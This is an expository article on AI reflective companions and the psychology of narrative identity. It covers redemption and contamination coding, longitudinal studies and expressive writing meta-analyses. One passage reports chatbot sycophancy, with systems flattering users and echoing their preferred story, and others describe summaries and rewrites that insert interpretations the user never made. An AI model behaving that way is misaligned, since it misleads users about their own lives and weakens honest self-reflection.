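# AI reflective companions and their influence on users' self-narratives

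## Life stories and the AI systems that ask about them

An AI reflective companion is an AI system that prompts, answers, summarises or rewrites a person's reflections on their own life. It may be a journalling app with a language model inside it, or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT that someone uses to go over their day. People who use one this way talk about quarrels, decisions and old grievances, and they usually also reveal some of their self-narrative, the story a person tells about who they are and how they became that way. Whether companions change these stories, how, and how much is partly a question about software, but answering it first requires understanding what a life story is.

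Much of the relevant psychology goes back to Dan McAdams of Northwestern University, who has argued since the mid-1980s that adults form an identity by making a story of their lives. In *Narrative Identity*, McAdams and McLean (2013) define narrative identity as an internalised and evolving life story that joins the reconstructed past to the imagined future and so gives a life some unity and purpose. People select which parts of their past to include in this story, and they can later change that selection.

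### Traits, goals and stories

McAdams (1995), in *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?*, uses a dinner party to show how a life story differs from the rest of a personality. He and his wife drive home talking about "Lynn", a freelance writer they have just met. After one evening they can list some of her traits: she is dominant, extraverted and a little moody. They can also guess at what McAdams calls personal concerns, such as goals, defences and roles. She seems to want recognition in her career, and she would like to believe in something. But they don't know how Lynn herself makes sense of her life. Her children live with her first husband, and she remarked that her own parents had believed in their children too much. These two things may be connected in her story, but nobody could tell that from her traits.

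McAdams treats the three levels (traits, goals and life stories) as independent, so that goals do not grow out of traits and stories do not grow out of goals. He thinks that full knowledge of Lynn's traits would reveal almost nothing about her identity, and that her full life story would be poor evidence about her traits. He argues for this more than he tests it. In 1995 researchers had mapped traits well but had barely mapped the other two levels, and his main point is that it was too early to derive one level from another.

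The levels also appear at different ages. Noba's *Self and Identity*, an online teaching text, describes the self as an actor with traits and roles, then as an agent with goals, and finally as the author of a life story. Children recognise themselves in mirrors by about their second birthday and start to organise themselves around goals in the first years of school. At five or six they can tell a decent story about something that happened to them, but they don't draw conclusions about themselves from several such stories until adolescence. Noba's example is a sixteen-year-old whose parents divorced when she was five. She remembers cheering up her anxious mother, notices that friends now bring her their boyfriend problems, and concludes that she should be a marriage counsellor. Another girl might have concluded from the same events that she had spent her childhood looking after other people.

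How people link events is the part of a life story most open to outside influence. McAdams and McLean describe a model in which people build a narrative identity slowly, by telling others about their experiences and editing and reinterpreting them as they go. If that is right, an AI system that responds to these stories could become part of the process.

### One job loss, told three ways

Mara, an invented example, is 43 and lays out pages for a regional newspaper. In January, after nine years there, she becomes head of the design desk. In April the publisher closes the desk and dismisses all six people on it. Over the summer she sends out thirty applications and gets two interviews but no offer. In September she starts teaching an evening class in page design two nights a week, for much less money. On the other nights she eats with her son, which she rarely managed before.

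By November she might tell this as a redemption sequence, an episode in which a bad situation leads to a good outcome. Her story would start in April and barely mention the thirty applications. She would say that the closure hit her hard, but that without it she would never have stood in front of a class or found out what her son is like at dinner.

She might also tell it as a contamination sequence, in which a bad outcome spoils a good situation. This version opens in January. She had waited nine years for the desk, she had it for three months, and she can no longer think of the promotion without feeling a fool. Under McAdams and McLean's definition, the later misery has to overwhelm or erase the good that came before it, so a sad ending alone would not make this contamination, but the way she now feels about the promotion does.

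Or the event may stay unresolved. The publisher closed the desk, she is teaching two nights a week, and she doesn't know yet what it all means.

Mara states nothing false in any of these versions, and the facts are the same throughout. She has changed only where the story begins and ends, and what she treats as the cause of what. The lack of an ending is not a reason to rank the unresolved version last. Redemptive tellings tend to accompany higher well-being, but McAdams and McLean also describe a two-step process in people who come out of hardship stronger. They first explore the experience at length, and then commit themselves to a positive resolution. Research links the exploring to personal growth and the resolving to happiness. Mara in November may be halfway through this process, and a companion that hurries her to a happy ending could cut short the exploration.

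### What can change while the story stays put

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) distinguishes self-knowledge, which is factual information about oneself, from self-understanding, which is the interpretation of that information and of one's actions. Self-narratives are the stories people construct about who they are and are becoming. Osler stresses that the three influence each other. Even so, one can change without the others. If Mara learns from a former colleague that the publisher had already settled on the closure when it promoted her, she gains self-knowledge. This might deepen the contamination story, relieve her of the suspicion that she ran the desk badly, or have little effect. If she then realises that she had wanted the title more than the work, her self-understanding changes, but she may still tell the story of the job loss exactly as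 before.

Self-concept consists of a person's beliefs about their own traits and abilities, which need not form a story. McAdams illustrates it with his eight-year-old daughter Amanda, who sees herself as shy and caring and knows that she skates well and that she lives in a white house. In McAdams's terms, such a list is not an identity. Mara could add "good teacher" to her list after one successful term while the job loss remains unresolved. She could also fully accept the redemption story and still believe that she is hopeless in interviews.

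There is some clinical evidence that people can keep their self-concept, the list of traits they would give themselves, after losing the memories they need to tell part of their life story. In *The Psychological Self as Actor, Agent, and Author*, McAdams retells the case of W. J., an eighteen-year-old student who fell, suffered a concussion and for about a week could recall no specific event from the previous nine to twelve months. Five days after the accident, psychologists asked her to rate her traits during her first semester, and they asked again four months later, when her memory had returned. The two sets of ratings agreed closely with each other and with her boyfriend's ratings of her. One patient with a head injury cannot show how a conversation affects a healthy person, but the case does make it risky to infer from a changed score on a trait questionnaire that a person's story has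 changed.

A changed belief about oneself also doesn't mean a changed personality. *Self and Identity in Personality Psychology* (McAdams, Trzesniewski and colleagues, 2021) reports that people judge their own traits and abilities moderately well, but on average overrate themselves by about a third of a standard deviation. Mara's new confidence in her teaching might be accurate, or it might reflect this bias.

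The difference between a person's inner life story and their account of it also matters for research. McAdams insists in his 1995 paper that what a person tells an interviewer is only a measure of that story, as a test score is a measure of an ability. A diary entry is another such measure, and a worse one if a language model wrote half of it.

### Asking, summarising, rewriting, recalling

A companion can act on Mara's telling in at least four ways. The simplest is to ask questions. Osler describes opening a chat with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, after a difficult day at work. Unlike a paper diary, Claude picks up certain points, asks about them and offers interpretations of the situation. Suppose Mara types out her year and the companion replies, "What has losing the desk made room for?" The question presupposes a gain, so almost any cooperative answer will be a redemption sequence, whatever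 she thought a minute earlier. If the companion had asked when she first sensed that something was wrong, she would have looked for the start of a decline. Asking "What happened after that?" would constrain her answer much less.

A summary leaves things out. Osler's example is the Apple photo app, which groups pictures into short videos. A video of family Christmases set to sentimental music suggests a loving family, but the angry faces may be missing because the software passed over them or nobody photographed them. A text summary can also leave out parts of Mara's story. A companion might summarise her long message as "You lost a job you had worked towards for nine years and found a new calling in teaching." Mara wrote that she teaches two nights a week. The system added the word "calling", omitted the applications, and gave her story an ending that her message did not have. She may well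 correct it, but a summary looks like her own material, so she has less reason to check it than she would a piece of advice.

When an AI system rewrites a user's account, its wording replaces the user's. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers from human-computer interaction, found that 30 of them treated the self as a narrative identity. One of the research systems it covers, Mind Probes, explores generative AI for therapeutic writing and for helping users construct new narratives. The review also includes a hypothetical example of an applicant whose AI-assisted essay sounds like somebody else. One possible reason is that the text has linked earlier experiences into a career story in which the applicant doesn't recognize themselves.

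Something similar might happen to Mara if she asks the AI to make a rambling entry clearer. Clear prose tends to use connectives, so the AI might turn "They closed the desk. I teach on Tuesdays" into "Although they closed the desk, it led me to teaching", which presents a sequence of events as cause and effect. The applicant in the review noticed the change, and Mara may too. If she doesn't, and later trusts the polished entry over her own memory, she is showing narrative deference, which means letting another party's account of one's experience take authority over one's own. The entry alone can't show whether she noticed or deferred. Better evidence would be uptake, the appearance in her later account of an interpretation the AI introduced. For instance, she might tell a friend in spring, unprompted, that teaching turned out to be her calling.

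Lastly, a companion can recall earlier entries. Osler's example is ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets new conversations draw on what the user said in old ones. In November the system might bring back a line Mara wrote in April, "I'm finished." Seen alongside the evening class, the line could show her recovery, or it could remind her of a despair she had begun to forget. Osler suggests that a mood record may help a depressed person remember that low periods pass, but that someone with years of recorded depression may find it harder to form a new story about being content. Recall also depends on what the company that runs the system chooses to keep. Osler borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Clowes, in which a man with early Alzheimer's relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. The company changes its subscription model, and the free version replaces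 his places with tourist sights.

In all of these cases the companion changes the user's story, but it could also reinforce the existing one. Osler worries that chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them (known as sycophancy), so a user who chooses carefully what to disclose hears their preferred story repeated back with what looks like independent confirmation. If Mara arrives convinced that the promotion made a fool of her, and the system agrees, she may hold that story more firmly. Similarly, in a short longitudinal study cited by McAdams and McLean, people were more likely to retain the meaning of a shared memory the more their romantic partner agreed with it. Osler's chapter is philosophical analysis and includes no measurements of users, so it shows how such influence could work but not how large it is.

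### People who do not live in stories

Everything so far assumes that Mara has a life story, or wants one. The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Against Narrativity* (2004), denies that everyone does. He rejects both the psychological thesis that human beings ordinarily experience their lives as some sort of story and the ethical thesis that a richly narrative outlook is essential to living well. He holds that some people are "Episodic", meaning that they know they have a past but don't feel that the self they experience now was there in it. Strawson counts himself among them, writing, "I have absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative with form." He remembers the water rushing up at him as he fell out of a boat, but has no feeling that this happened to the self he now is.

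An Episodic Mara would remember the closure and could list her skills, but she would not experience April as a chapter in a story. Strawson thinks the narrative view needlessly distresses people who do not fit it and could do damage in psychotherapy. The same worry applies to software that keeps asking users how an event made them who they are.

Some defenders of narrative made concessions. Marya Schechtman, one of Strawson's main targets, accepted his report as plausible and revised her theory to fit it. Mark Robert Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, thinks this was a mistake. He points out that the evidence consists of Strawson's description of his own mind and his reading of other writers, most of whom are dead and cannot confirm it. Clinicians do see narrative break down, but in people with psychological problems. Soldiers in combat shock cannot put events in order, and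 people with borderline personality disorder may lose the sense of a self that extends through time. Taylor therefore places the burden of proof on Strawson. He also makes a moral argument that a person with no stake in their own past and future would lack the capacity for integrity.

Taylor is right that the evidence is thin, but his clinical cases support his argument less than they appear to. A contented Episodic has no reason to seek clinical help, and losing one's story in a catastrophe differs from never having had one. Taylor grants that the cases are not conclusive. Lukić (2024), who also argues against Strawson, allows for a very small number of exceptions. McAdams's claim was also narrower than the thesis Strawson attacks. In 1995 he described identity as a problem mainly for adults in modern Western societies, and not equally pressing for all of them.

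The theory therefore still describes many people, but the objection makes individual transcripts harder to interpret. If an Episodic user's story does not change after months with a companion, the user may have had no story to change. If that user does give a neat account of how losing a job led them to become a teacher, they may have put it together only because they were asked.

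## Long-term studies of redemption and contamination in life stories

Psychologists who study life stories also collect them by asking questions, commonly through the Life Story Interview, in which people describe key scenes such as a high point, a low point and a turning point. Mansfield, Carrington and Shaw (2025), in *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults*, used only the turning-point question, which students answered in an online form. They asked students to describe an episode that marked an important change, including what happened, who was involved and what they were thinking and feeling. They then asked what the event "says about you as a person or about your life". This wording prompts students to connect the event to the self, much as a companion's question might.

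Mansfield and colleagues excluded a quarter of the students who took part because their responses couldn't be scored. These students wrote a sentence or less, named an event without describing it, or didn't follow the prompt. Many were probably just in a hurry. But if Strawson is right that some people don't experience their lives as stories, some of those people may be among the excluded students, and we would then learn little about them from the findings.

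### Scoring a story by hand

Trained coders score redemption by judging whether the teller's situation is good or bad at the beginning and end of each story. Mansfield's coders scored the change between the two from −2 to +2, with positive scores for redemption and negative scores for contamination. This range would result if a bad state counted as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a good one as +1. Mara, the page designer, would then get +2 for the version that runs from the closure of her desk to her evening class, and −2 for the version that starts with her promotion and ends with her feeling a fool. Her unresolved version is harder to place because it starts badly and ends in uncertainty. A coder might give it +1, which Mansfield and colleagues counted as redemptive when they later sorted the stories into two groups, redemptive and non-redemptive.

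Other researchers use stricter criteria. *With a little help from my friends*, a study of friendship and narrative identity in adolescence, scores stories from 0 to 2. A story gets 0 unless it moves from a clearly bad state to a clearly good one. It gets 1 if the good state only follows the bad one in time, and 2 if the good state rests on a reinterpretation of the bad event. Mara would get 1 for saying that she lost her job and now enjoys teaching, and 2 for saying that she would never have taught if she hadn't lost it. An AI system that tidies her diary could raise her score from 1 to 2 by adding a connective. The study wouldn't have registered this change, because the researchers then merged the scores into a yes or no, as earlier studies had done.

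The rules for contamination vary too. In McAdams and McLean's definition, a bad outcome must spoil something good. *Coding Psychological Constructs in Text Using Mechanical Turk* tested whether untrained online workers could do the coding, and under its instructions, stories that go from bad to worse also counted. By that rule, Mara's summer would be a contamination sequence even if she never mentioned the promotion, because she lost her job and then sent out thirty applications without getting an offer. Two teams using different rules could therefore find different amounts of contamination in the same stories.

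Agency and communion describe a story's content more than its ending. *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples as Predictors of Relationship Satisfaction* uses typical coding rules, scoring each theme from −2 to +2. Agency is the teller's expression of being able to affect their own life, start changes and have some control over what happens. Communion is connection with other people, including love, friendship and care. "I took whatever work I could get" would put Mara low on agency, and "I decided to try teaching" would put her higher, though both sentences could describe the same week. Her dinners with her son would count towards communion.

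Coders can learn to apply these rules consistently. Mansfield's coders practised on old stories until they agreed on 80 per cent of them, and then the researchers tested them on a fifth of the new ones. For redemption, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when coders' scores match perfectly, was 0.87. Agreement was lower on a story's main theme, such as mastery or closeness to others. Coders matched 75 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches, of 0.64. It seems easier to see that a story ends well than to decide what it is about. High agreement shows only that the coders share a rule, so it doesn't show whether a story that ends in uncertainty should count as redemption.

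### Do stories add anything to traits?

McAdams and colleagues developed the categories of redemption and contamination in 2001, and the basic finding about them has changed little since. As Mansfield and colleagues summarise it, adults whose life stories contain redemptive imagery tend to report more life satisfaction and self-esteem, a stronger sense that their lives are coherent, and less depression. Dunlop, Lind and colleagues describe all four themes (redemption, contamination, agency and communion) as robustly related to well-being.

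Adler and colleagues concluded in their review, *The Incremental Validity of Narrative Identity in Predicting Well-Being* (2016), that life stories improve both estimates of people's current well-being and predictions of their later well-being, even when other measures are already included. This added predictive value is called incremental validity. Stories have it if, for example, among people with the same scores for extraversion and neuroticism, those who tell more agentic stories tend to be better off. This matters because cheerful people might simply tell cheerful stories, in which case a short questionnaire would measure the same trait with less effort.

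Adler and colleagues sort the features of life stories into motivational themes, affective themes, themes of integrative meaning (what the teller takes an event to mean for their life) and structural elements such as coherence. They find the evidence weakest for structure. Their review of published studies gives no single pooled figure, so it is stronger evidence that stories add something than of how much they add.

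McLean and colleagues (2020), in *The Empirical Structure of Narrative Identity*, cut the list of narrative features to an "initial big three". Mansfield and colleagues call redemption a hybrid of these dimensions because it draws both on motivational and affective themes and on autobiographical reasoning, which means working out how an event bears on who one is. A higher redemption score could therefore mean that Mara feels better about the closure or that she has worked out what it had to do with her, and a companion might bring about one without the other.

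More recent work supports the claim that life stories provide information that personality traits don't. Lind, Ture and colleagues (2024), in *Narrative Identity, Traits, and Trajectories of Depression and Well-Being*, followed 157 adults for nine years, starting at an average age of 56. Every year the participants rated their well-being and depressive symptoms and wrote about the greatest challenge in their lives, producing 1,211 accounts. Agency and communion in these accounts were associated with well-being and depression across the nine years, even after accounting for traits.

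An earlier pair of studies, *Variation in narrative identity is associated with trajectories of mental health over several years* (2015), also included redemption and contamination. In the first, coders scored core scenes from the life stories of 89 people in late midlife, and the researchers then measured the participants' health once a year for four years. The second used matched pairs. In an example from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, a 56-year-old African American woman with a college education and breast cancer would be paired with a woman of the same age, race and education who had stayed healthy. In both studies, people who told their life stories differently also differed in how their mental health changed over the following years. The matching makes it unlikely that age or education explains this, but other factors, such as money, a good marriage or a job with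 sick pay, could.

### Does the story change first?

Nearly all of these results compare different people, and they show that people with agentic stories tend to be happier than people without them. A companion can only change the story Mara tells, so the most directly relevant evidence is about whether the same person is better off after she starts to tell her life with more agency than she was before.

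The strongest evidence of this kind comes from psychotherapy. In *Living into the story* (2012), Adler followed 47 adults over 12 assessment points. They wrote a narrative and completed a measure of mental health before therapy began and after every session. Coders scored nearly 600 narratives for agency and coherence. Agency rose over the course of therapy, but coherence did not. Clients whose agency rose also tended to improve, and in Adler's models of the timing, the change in agency came before the change in mental health. This held regardless of clients' demographics, personality traits or level of ego development.

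That result is striking but easy to overinterpret. *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment of avoidant personality disorder*, a later case study, points out that Adler's clients were writing about their therapy sessions rather than retelling their lives. A client who writes "I finally said what I wanted" has shown some agency, but perhaps only in therapy, and the sentence may be more an early sign of recovery than a cause of it. The focus on sessions may also explain why coherence stayed flat, since most research on coherence uses stories about the more distant past.

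William Dunlop and Jessica Tracy's 2013 study of alcohol recovery also recorded the story before the outcome. People who had recently stopped drinking described their last drink. According to Mansfield and colleagues' summary, those who described a bad beginning that led to a positive change in themselves were more likely to be sober several months later. Because the outcome is a behaviour, it is harder to argue that the researchers measured the same good mood twice. But someone with a milder dependence, or whose family was already supporting them, might find it easier both to see the last drink as a turning point and to stay sober.

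Mansfield and colleagues read the longitudinal studies as suggesting that meaning-making is "a causal force in people's lives". The order of events doesn't establish that. If the story changed first, the later improvement in mood can't have caused that change, but something else may have caused both. Suppose Mara gets a permanent teaching post in December and tells her sister that evening that losing the desk was the best thing that ever happened to her. Her sleep and mood recover more slowly, and she scores better on a depression questionnaire in February. A researcher who had only her stories and questionnaires would see redemption followed by better mental health, although the new job caused both. In Adler's study, the therapy itself might have caused both, by changing how clients wrote within weeks and how they felt somewhat later.

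Some of the newest studies find that changes in people's life stories do not predict their later well-being. Ture, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Agency and Communion Across Nine Years of Middle Adulthood*, interviewed 128 adults at about 55, 60 and 65 and coded five scenes from each interview. People whose stories showed more fulfilled agency and communion across the three interviews had greater well-being and life satisfaction at 65. But neither theme changed significantly within individuals over the nine years, and the small changes that did occur did not predict how people were doing at the end.

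This doesn't contradict Lind and colleagues, whose result could come largely from lasting differences between people, but it limits what one can conclude from their result. The two studies share two authors and both cover nine years starting in the mid-fifties, so their participants may overlap, and it would be unwise to count them as two independent confirmations that agentic people are happier.

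A study of younger people had similar results. *Narrative Agency and Communion as Predictors of Trait and State Self-Esteem Dynamics* (2025) followed 281 Dutch master's students for two years as they moved from university into work. Students who described a past turning point with more agency or communion had higher self-esteem at the start, but neither theme predicted how their general level of self-esteem changed afterwards. The researchers found some evidence that students with agentic stories had steadier self-esteem from day to day, but not from moment to moment within a day.

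These null results perhaps count less against Adler's than it first appears. In Ture's study the stories hardly changed, and in the Dutch study the students hardly differed from each other in how their self-esteem developed, so there wasn't much for a statistical model to predict. Adler studied people who had sought help and who wrote after every session, so he had more change to work with and a better chance of detecting it. His result may hold for people who are deliberately trying to change and have little to do with people living through an ordinary decade. Someone who writes to a companion every night after losing a job might resemble either group.

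To judge whether a companion has changed a user's story, it also helps to know how much life stories change without one. Kemper, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, asked 172 people aged 8 to 77 to tell their whole lives briefly, four times over 12 years. Rank-order stability, the extent to which the people who score highest at one time still score highest at another, was moderate for fulfilled agency and fulfilled communion over four and eight years. People tended to keep their place, but many moved up or down. A user whose entries become more agentic during a year with a companion may therefore have been heading that way already. To rule this out, researchers would need a comparison group that kept a diary without a companion. To find out whether the new story benefits the user, they would need experiments that assign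 people to retell their lives.

### A favoured ending in the United States

Redemption and well-being may also go together because of the people listening to the story. Narrative researchers use "master narrative" to mean a plot that a culture values and offers its members. McAdams argues that redemption is a master narrative in the United States. He found it in the life stories of highly generative adults (people with a strong concern for the next generation) and, according to Newswise, traces it back to the earliest European settlers. In this plot, the protagonist is special or lucky as a child, goes out into a dangerous world with a few firm beliefs, and meets one misfortune after another. McAdams treats these life stories as evidence about American society as much as about the people who tell them. Mansfield and colleagues list familiar versions of the plot, such as sin to salvation,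 rags to riches and sickness to health.

If American listeners reward this plot, people who can supply it may feel better because of how they are received, and people who can't may be worse off. In *Who has to tell their trauma story and how hard will it be?*, Delker, Salton and colleagues (2020) tested listeners' reactions in a set of experiments with 1,872 American adults. The researchers wrote first-person accounts of six traumas, of about 120 words each. Two were about sexual violence, and the others were about a car accident, a hurricane, a serious childhood illness and the sudden death of a friend. Each account had three versions. In one the teller was still suffering at the end, in another the teller had grown, and in the third the teller had also taken up the cause of helping other victims. Participants read randomly chosen versions and rated both the story and the teller.

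Readers liked storytellers more when they had grown from their trauma than when they were still suffering. On a five-point likeability scale, tellers of accident, hurricane, illness and bereavement stories averaged 3.53 when they had grown and 2.92 when they were still suffering. For sexual violence, the averages were 3.33 and 2.82. The ending made a difference of at least half a point, considerably more than the kind of trauma did. These ratings come from an exploratory part of the research that Delker and colleagues had not registered in advance. They used the ratings to compare kinds of trauma, not endings, so the comparison of endings here is simple subtraction. It agrees with earlier American research they cite, in which readers preferred redemptive stories and judged their tellers to be more conscientious and emotionally stable.

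A redemptive ending helped some tellers more than others. When the trauma was an accident or an illness, it lowered the average rating of how difficult the story seemed to share from 3.78 to 3.23. For sexual violence, the rating fell only from 4.43 to 4.26. Readers also found survivors of sexual violence less likeable than other survivors, whatever the ending. So if a companion helps a survivor of sexual violence find a redemptive version of their story, listeners may still receive it less warmly than they would other survivors' redemptive stories. However, the readers were mostly students judging anonymous strangers from one paragraph, and friends who had known the teller for years might react very differently.

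Redemption may not be the preferred ending outside the United States. Mansfield and colleagues describe cross-national work by Turner and colleagues on low points and life challenges, which found that both the frequency of redemption and its relation to well-being varied by country. In some countries, people were more inclined to accept a difficulty than to be transformed by it. Mansfield and colleagues also describe a British study that asked participants to imagine how a national tragedy would affect someone who had lived through it. Participants were as likely to tell a story of recuperation, in which the person carries on with lasting scars, as one of redemption.

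Mansfield's own comparison of American and British students gives some support to defenders of redemption. Of the 107 American students, 66 per cent told their turning point as a redemption story, compared with 60 per cent of the 25 British students, and the difference was not statistically significant. The students also rated their mood and well-being just before and just after writing. In both samples, those who wrote more redemptive stories tended to report larger improvements, although the correlations were significant only among the Americans, and only for positive emotion and well-being. If British students tell redemptive stories about as often and also feel better afterwards, the benefit can't come entirely from meeting an American expectation. Mansfield and colleagues suggest that imagining a stranger's tragedy and remembering one's own may call for different endings.

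This reply rests on very few people. With 25 students, the true British figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, and about a quarter of that sample were citizens of other countries. The students also wrote and rated their stories in one sitting, so someone who was already cheering up may have written a happier ending. Unresolved trauma, where the harm continues, was also a more likely theme in the British sample, though it appeared in both. One student wrote about a best friend who died at 17 when her boyfriend, leaving after an argument, backed his car into her. At the end of the account, the student describes a hole in their chest that nobody can do anything about.

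Redemptive stories are less common than their reputation suggests, even in the United States. Mansfield and colleagues cite earlier research in which Americans gave redemptive accounts of fewer than half of their important memories, including the difficult ones. Their own figure of 66 per cent is higher, perhaps partly because they counted any improvement between the beginning and end of a story. An AI companion that looked for a gain in every bad day would produce far more redemptive stories than Americans do on their own.

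## Experiments on expressive writing and on rewriting one's story

The long-term studies do not settle whether telling one's life differently makes anyone better off, because the people in them chose their own stories. In an experiment, researchers assign the writing tasks at random, so advantages such as a new job or a supportive family should be about equally common in every group. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on expressive writing, in which people spend a few short sessions writing about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a hard experience. They get a prompt but no reply, which makes expressive writing a natural baseline for an AI companion. Some trials of AI-guided reflection use journalling alone as their comparison.

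### Four evenings in November 1983

*Confronting a Traumatic Event* (Pennebaker and Beall, 1986) introduced the expressive writing method in a study of 46 psychology students. The students were told they would write on four consecutive evenings, either on a set topic or about their own traumatic experiences. They filled in questionnaires about their anxiety and health, and were then randomly assigned to one of four groups. The control group described a different everyday subject each evening, such as their living room or their shoes, as objectively as possible. The other three groups wrote about upsetting experiences. One wrote only about their feelings, one narrated only what had happened, and one did both.

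Each evening, one experimenter repeated the instructions. A second, who didn't know which group the student belonged to, led the student to a private cubicle, asked for ratings of symptoms and moods, and took blood pressure and pulse. The second experimenter then handed over a blank pad and left the student to write for 15 minutes, then returned, repeated the measurements, and asked how personal the essay was and how much of it the student had already told other people.

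Many of the students wrote about serious events. One woman had taught her brother to sail, and he drowned on his first trip alone. A man recalled that when he was about nine, his father left home and blamed him for the divorce. Students who wrote about their feelings tended to be in a worse mood after the session than before it, whereas the controls usually felt a little better.

The study became famous for its result on visits to the student health centre for illness. Students who wrote about both facts and feelings averaged 0.54 visits each both before and after the experiment, while the average in the other groups rose from about 0.3 to between 1.3 and 1.6. One would expect a rise, because the count before the experiment covered 11 weeks and the count afterwards covered six months, so the group that wrote about both is unusual for not having one. These 11 students made six visits in total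 during the six months, and the 12 controls made 16.

A field of research was built on this small difference, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Pennebaker and Beall called their results promising rather than definitive. Before the follow-up began, they had also told the students that writing might improve their health, which could have affected who went to the doctor. Some students had also started writing about their troubles on their own. One student who had written about both facts and feelings reported months later, "It made me think a lot—But I'm still in the same situation."

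In the standard version of expressive writing, people write for about 20 minutes on three consecutive days. Under the usual instructions, they may also connect the topic to their past, present and future, and to the person they have been or would like to be. The task is therefore close to writing a self-narrative, but researchers have mostly measured its effects on health and mood.

### From 0.47 to almost nothing

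Smyth (1998), in *Written Emotional Expression*, pooled 13 randomised experiments with 806 physically and psychologically healthy people. On average, participants who did expressive writing fared 0.47 standard deviations better than controls (Cohen's d). The effect was larger for psychological well-being (0.66) and for bodily measures such as immune function (0.68), and close to zero for habits such as exercise and drinking. Pennebaker had co-authored eight of the studies, but the other five had slightly larger effects, so the result did not depend on his laboratory.

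The estimated benefit of expressive writing shrank as the number of studies grew. *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) collected 146 randomised studies and found an average effect of r = 0.075, where r is the correlation between being in the writing group and doing well. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) found no lasting effect on depression in 39 trials. *Effect of Expressive Writing Intervention on Health Outcomes in Breast Cancer Patients* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2015) found fewer bodily symptoms for up to three months but no psychological benefit. In *Do expressive writing interventions have positive effects on Koreans?* (Lee, Kim and Lim, 2023), correcting for studies that had probably gone unpublished halved the average effect.

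| Meta-analysis | Studies | Participants | Outcome | Effect (positive favours writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth | 13 | Healthy people | Health, well-being and functioning after at least a month | 0.47 |
| Frattaroli | 146 | Healthy and clinical groups | Physical and psychological health | 0.15 (converted from r) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 11 | Women with breast cancer | Mood and bodily symptoms | None on mood; fewer symptoms for up to three months |
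| Reinhold and colleagues | 39 | Adults not selected for physical illness or trauma | Depressive symptoms after about six months | 0.03, not significant |
| Lee and colleagues | 29 | Koreans, including children | Psychological and physical health, general functioning | 0.33, or 0.16 after correction |

Other reviews are just as divided. In *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023) count three meta-analyses that support expressive writing and three that found no effect, including two older ones with 61 and 30 studies. Reviewers sometimes disagree even about what an earlier review found. Reinhold and colleagues write that a 2004 meta-analysis of people with physical or mental illness found no significant psychological effect, while Rude and colleagues report that it found small effects on mood, depression, anxiety and sleep.

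The disagreement is partly about method. Smyth used a fixed-effects analysis, which usually treats all studies as estimates of one true effect, so its result applies mainly to the studies included. Frattaroli used a random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and better predicts what a new study would find. The effects in Smyth's sample varied more than chance would explain. One study had an effect of about 2, and without it the average was 0.41.

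The reviews also covered different people and outcomes. Smyth combined immune tests, grades and mood into one average, so his 0.47 isn't an estimate for any one of them. Zhou and colleagues found a benefit for physical health but not for mental health. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a recent systematic review, reports almost the reverse, with the most consistent benefits for stress, depressive symptoms and distress after trauma. This may be because sick patients have more room to improve in their physical symptoms and overworked nurses in their stress, but the difference could also be noise.

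The findings on depression can be compared more closely. Frattaroli found a small effect, r = 0.073, or a d of about 0.15. In the trials that Reinhold and colleagues pooled, writers were very slightly less depressed than controls immediately after the last session (0.09), but by the first follow-up, on average six months later, the difference was 0.03. The margin of error at follow-up was wide enough to include Frattaroli's figure, mostly because of one trial with an implausibly large effect. When the researchers left that trial out, any benefit greater than about 0.03 became unlikely. Their null result therefore conflicts with Frattaroli's for the people they studied. But they had excluded samples chosen for trauma or physical illness, and people in those samples might benefit more.

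Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, seems to affect only part of this literature. It clearly distorted the Korean studies. Reinhold and colleagues found no sign of it, although they couldn't obtain seven possibly relevant studies, all old dissertations. In Smyth's collection, the unpublished studies had larger effects on well-being than the published ones.

### What 0.15 means for one person

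For groups of equal size, the conversion from a correlation to a d is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.15 / √(1 − 0.0056) ≈ 0.15.

On a mood questionnaire whose scores have a standard deviation of ten points, writing would improve the average score by a point and a half. If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen writer would score better than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if writing had no effect.

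Smyth explains his result with a binomial effect size display, which turns a correlation into two success rates. His r of 0.23 corresponds to an illness rate of 61 per cent among controls and 38 per cent among writers. Frattaroli's r of 0.075 gives about 54 and 46 per cent. At that effect size, about 13 people would have to write for one more of them to stay well. These percentages illustrate the correlation and are not actual illness rates, because the method assumes that half of all participants fall ill.

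Reinhold and colleagues report that Frattaroli still considered the effect worthwhile because writing is free and people can do it alone. That is reasonable advice for a public health office, but it is of little use to an individual. Everyone, including Mara, might gain a point and a half, or a few people might gain a lot while most gain nothing and some get worse. The average would be the same in both cases. Reinhold and colleagues suspect that people respond differently, because scores within the trials varied a good deal.

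### Secrets, exposure and "because"

Pennebaker's original explanation was inhibition. He proposed that keeping a painful event to oneself takes effort, that this effort strains the body over time, and that writing relieves the strain. Some evidence from his own first experiment doesn't fit this well. Of the students who wrote only facts, 64 per cent disclosed something very personal that they had hardly told anyone on at least one evening, compared with 55 per cent of those who wrote about both facts and feelings. Yet the students who wrote only facts visited the health centre about as often afterwards as the controls. A defender of the theory could answer that these students were still holding back their feelings, as instructed.

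If inhibition is what matters, people who suppress their emotions more should benefit more. Lee and colleagues tested this by looking at Korea, where, they argue, people tend to see emotional expression as something to control. The corrected effect was almost the same as Frattaroli's. Smyth had reasoned that writing should help more with older traumas because people have inhibited them for longer, but the age of the trauma made no significant difference to the overall effect across his studies. People who wrote only about current troubles did best on psychological well-being.

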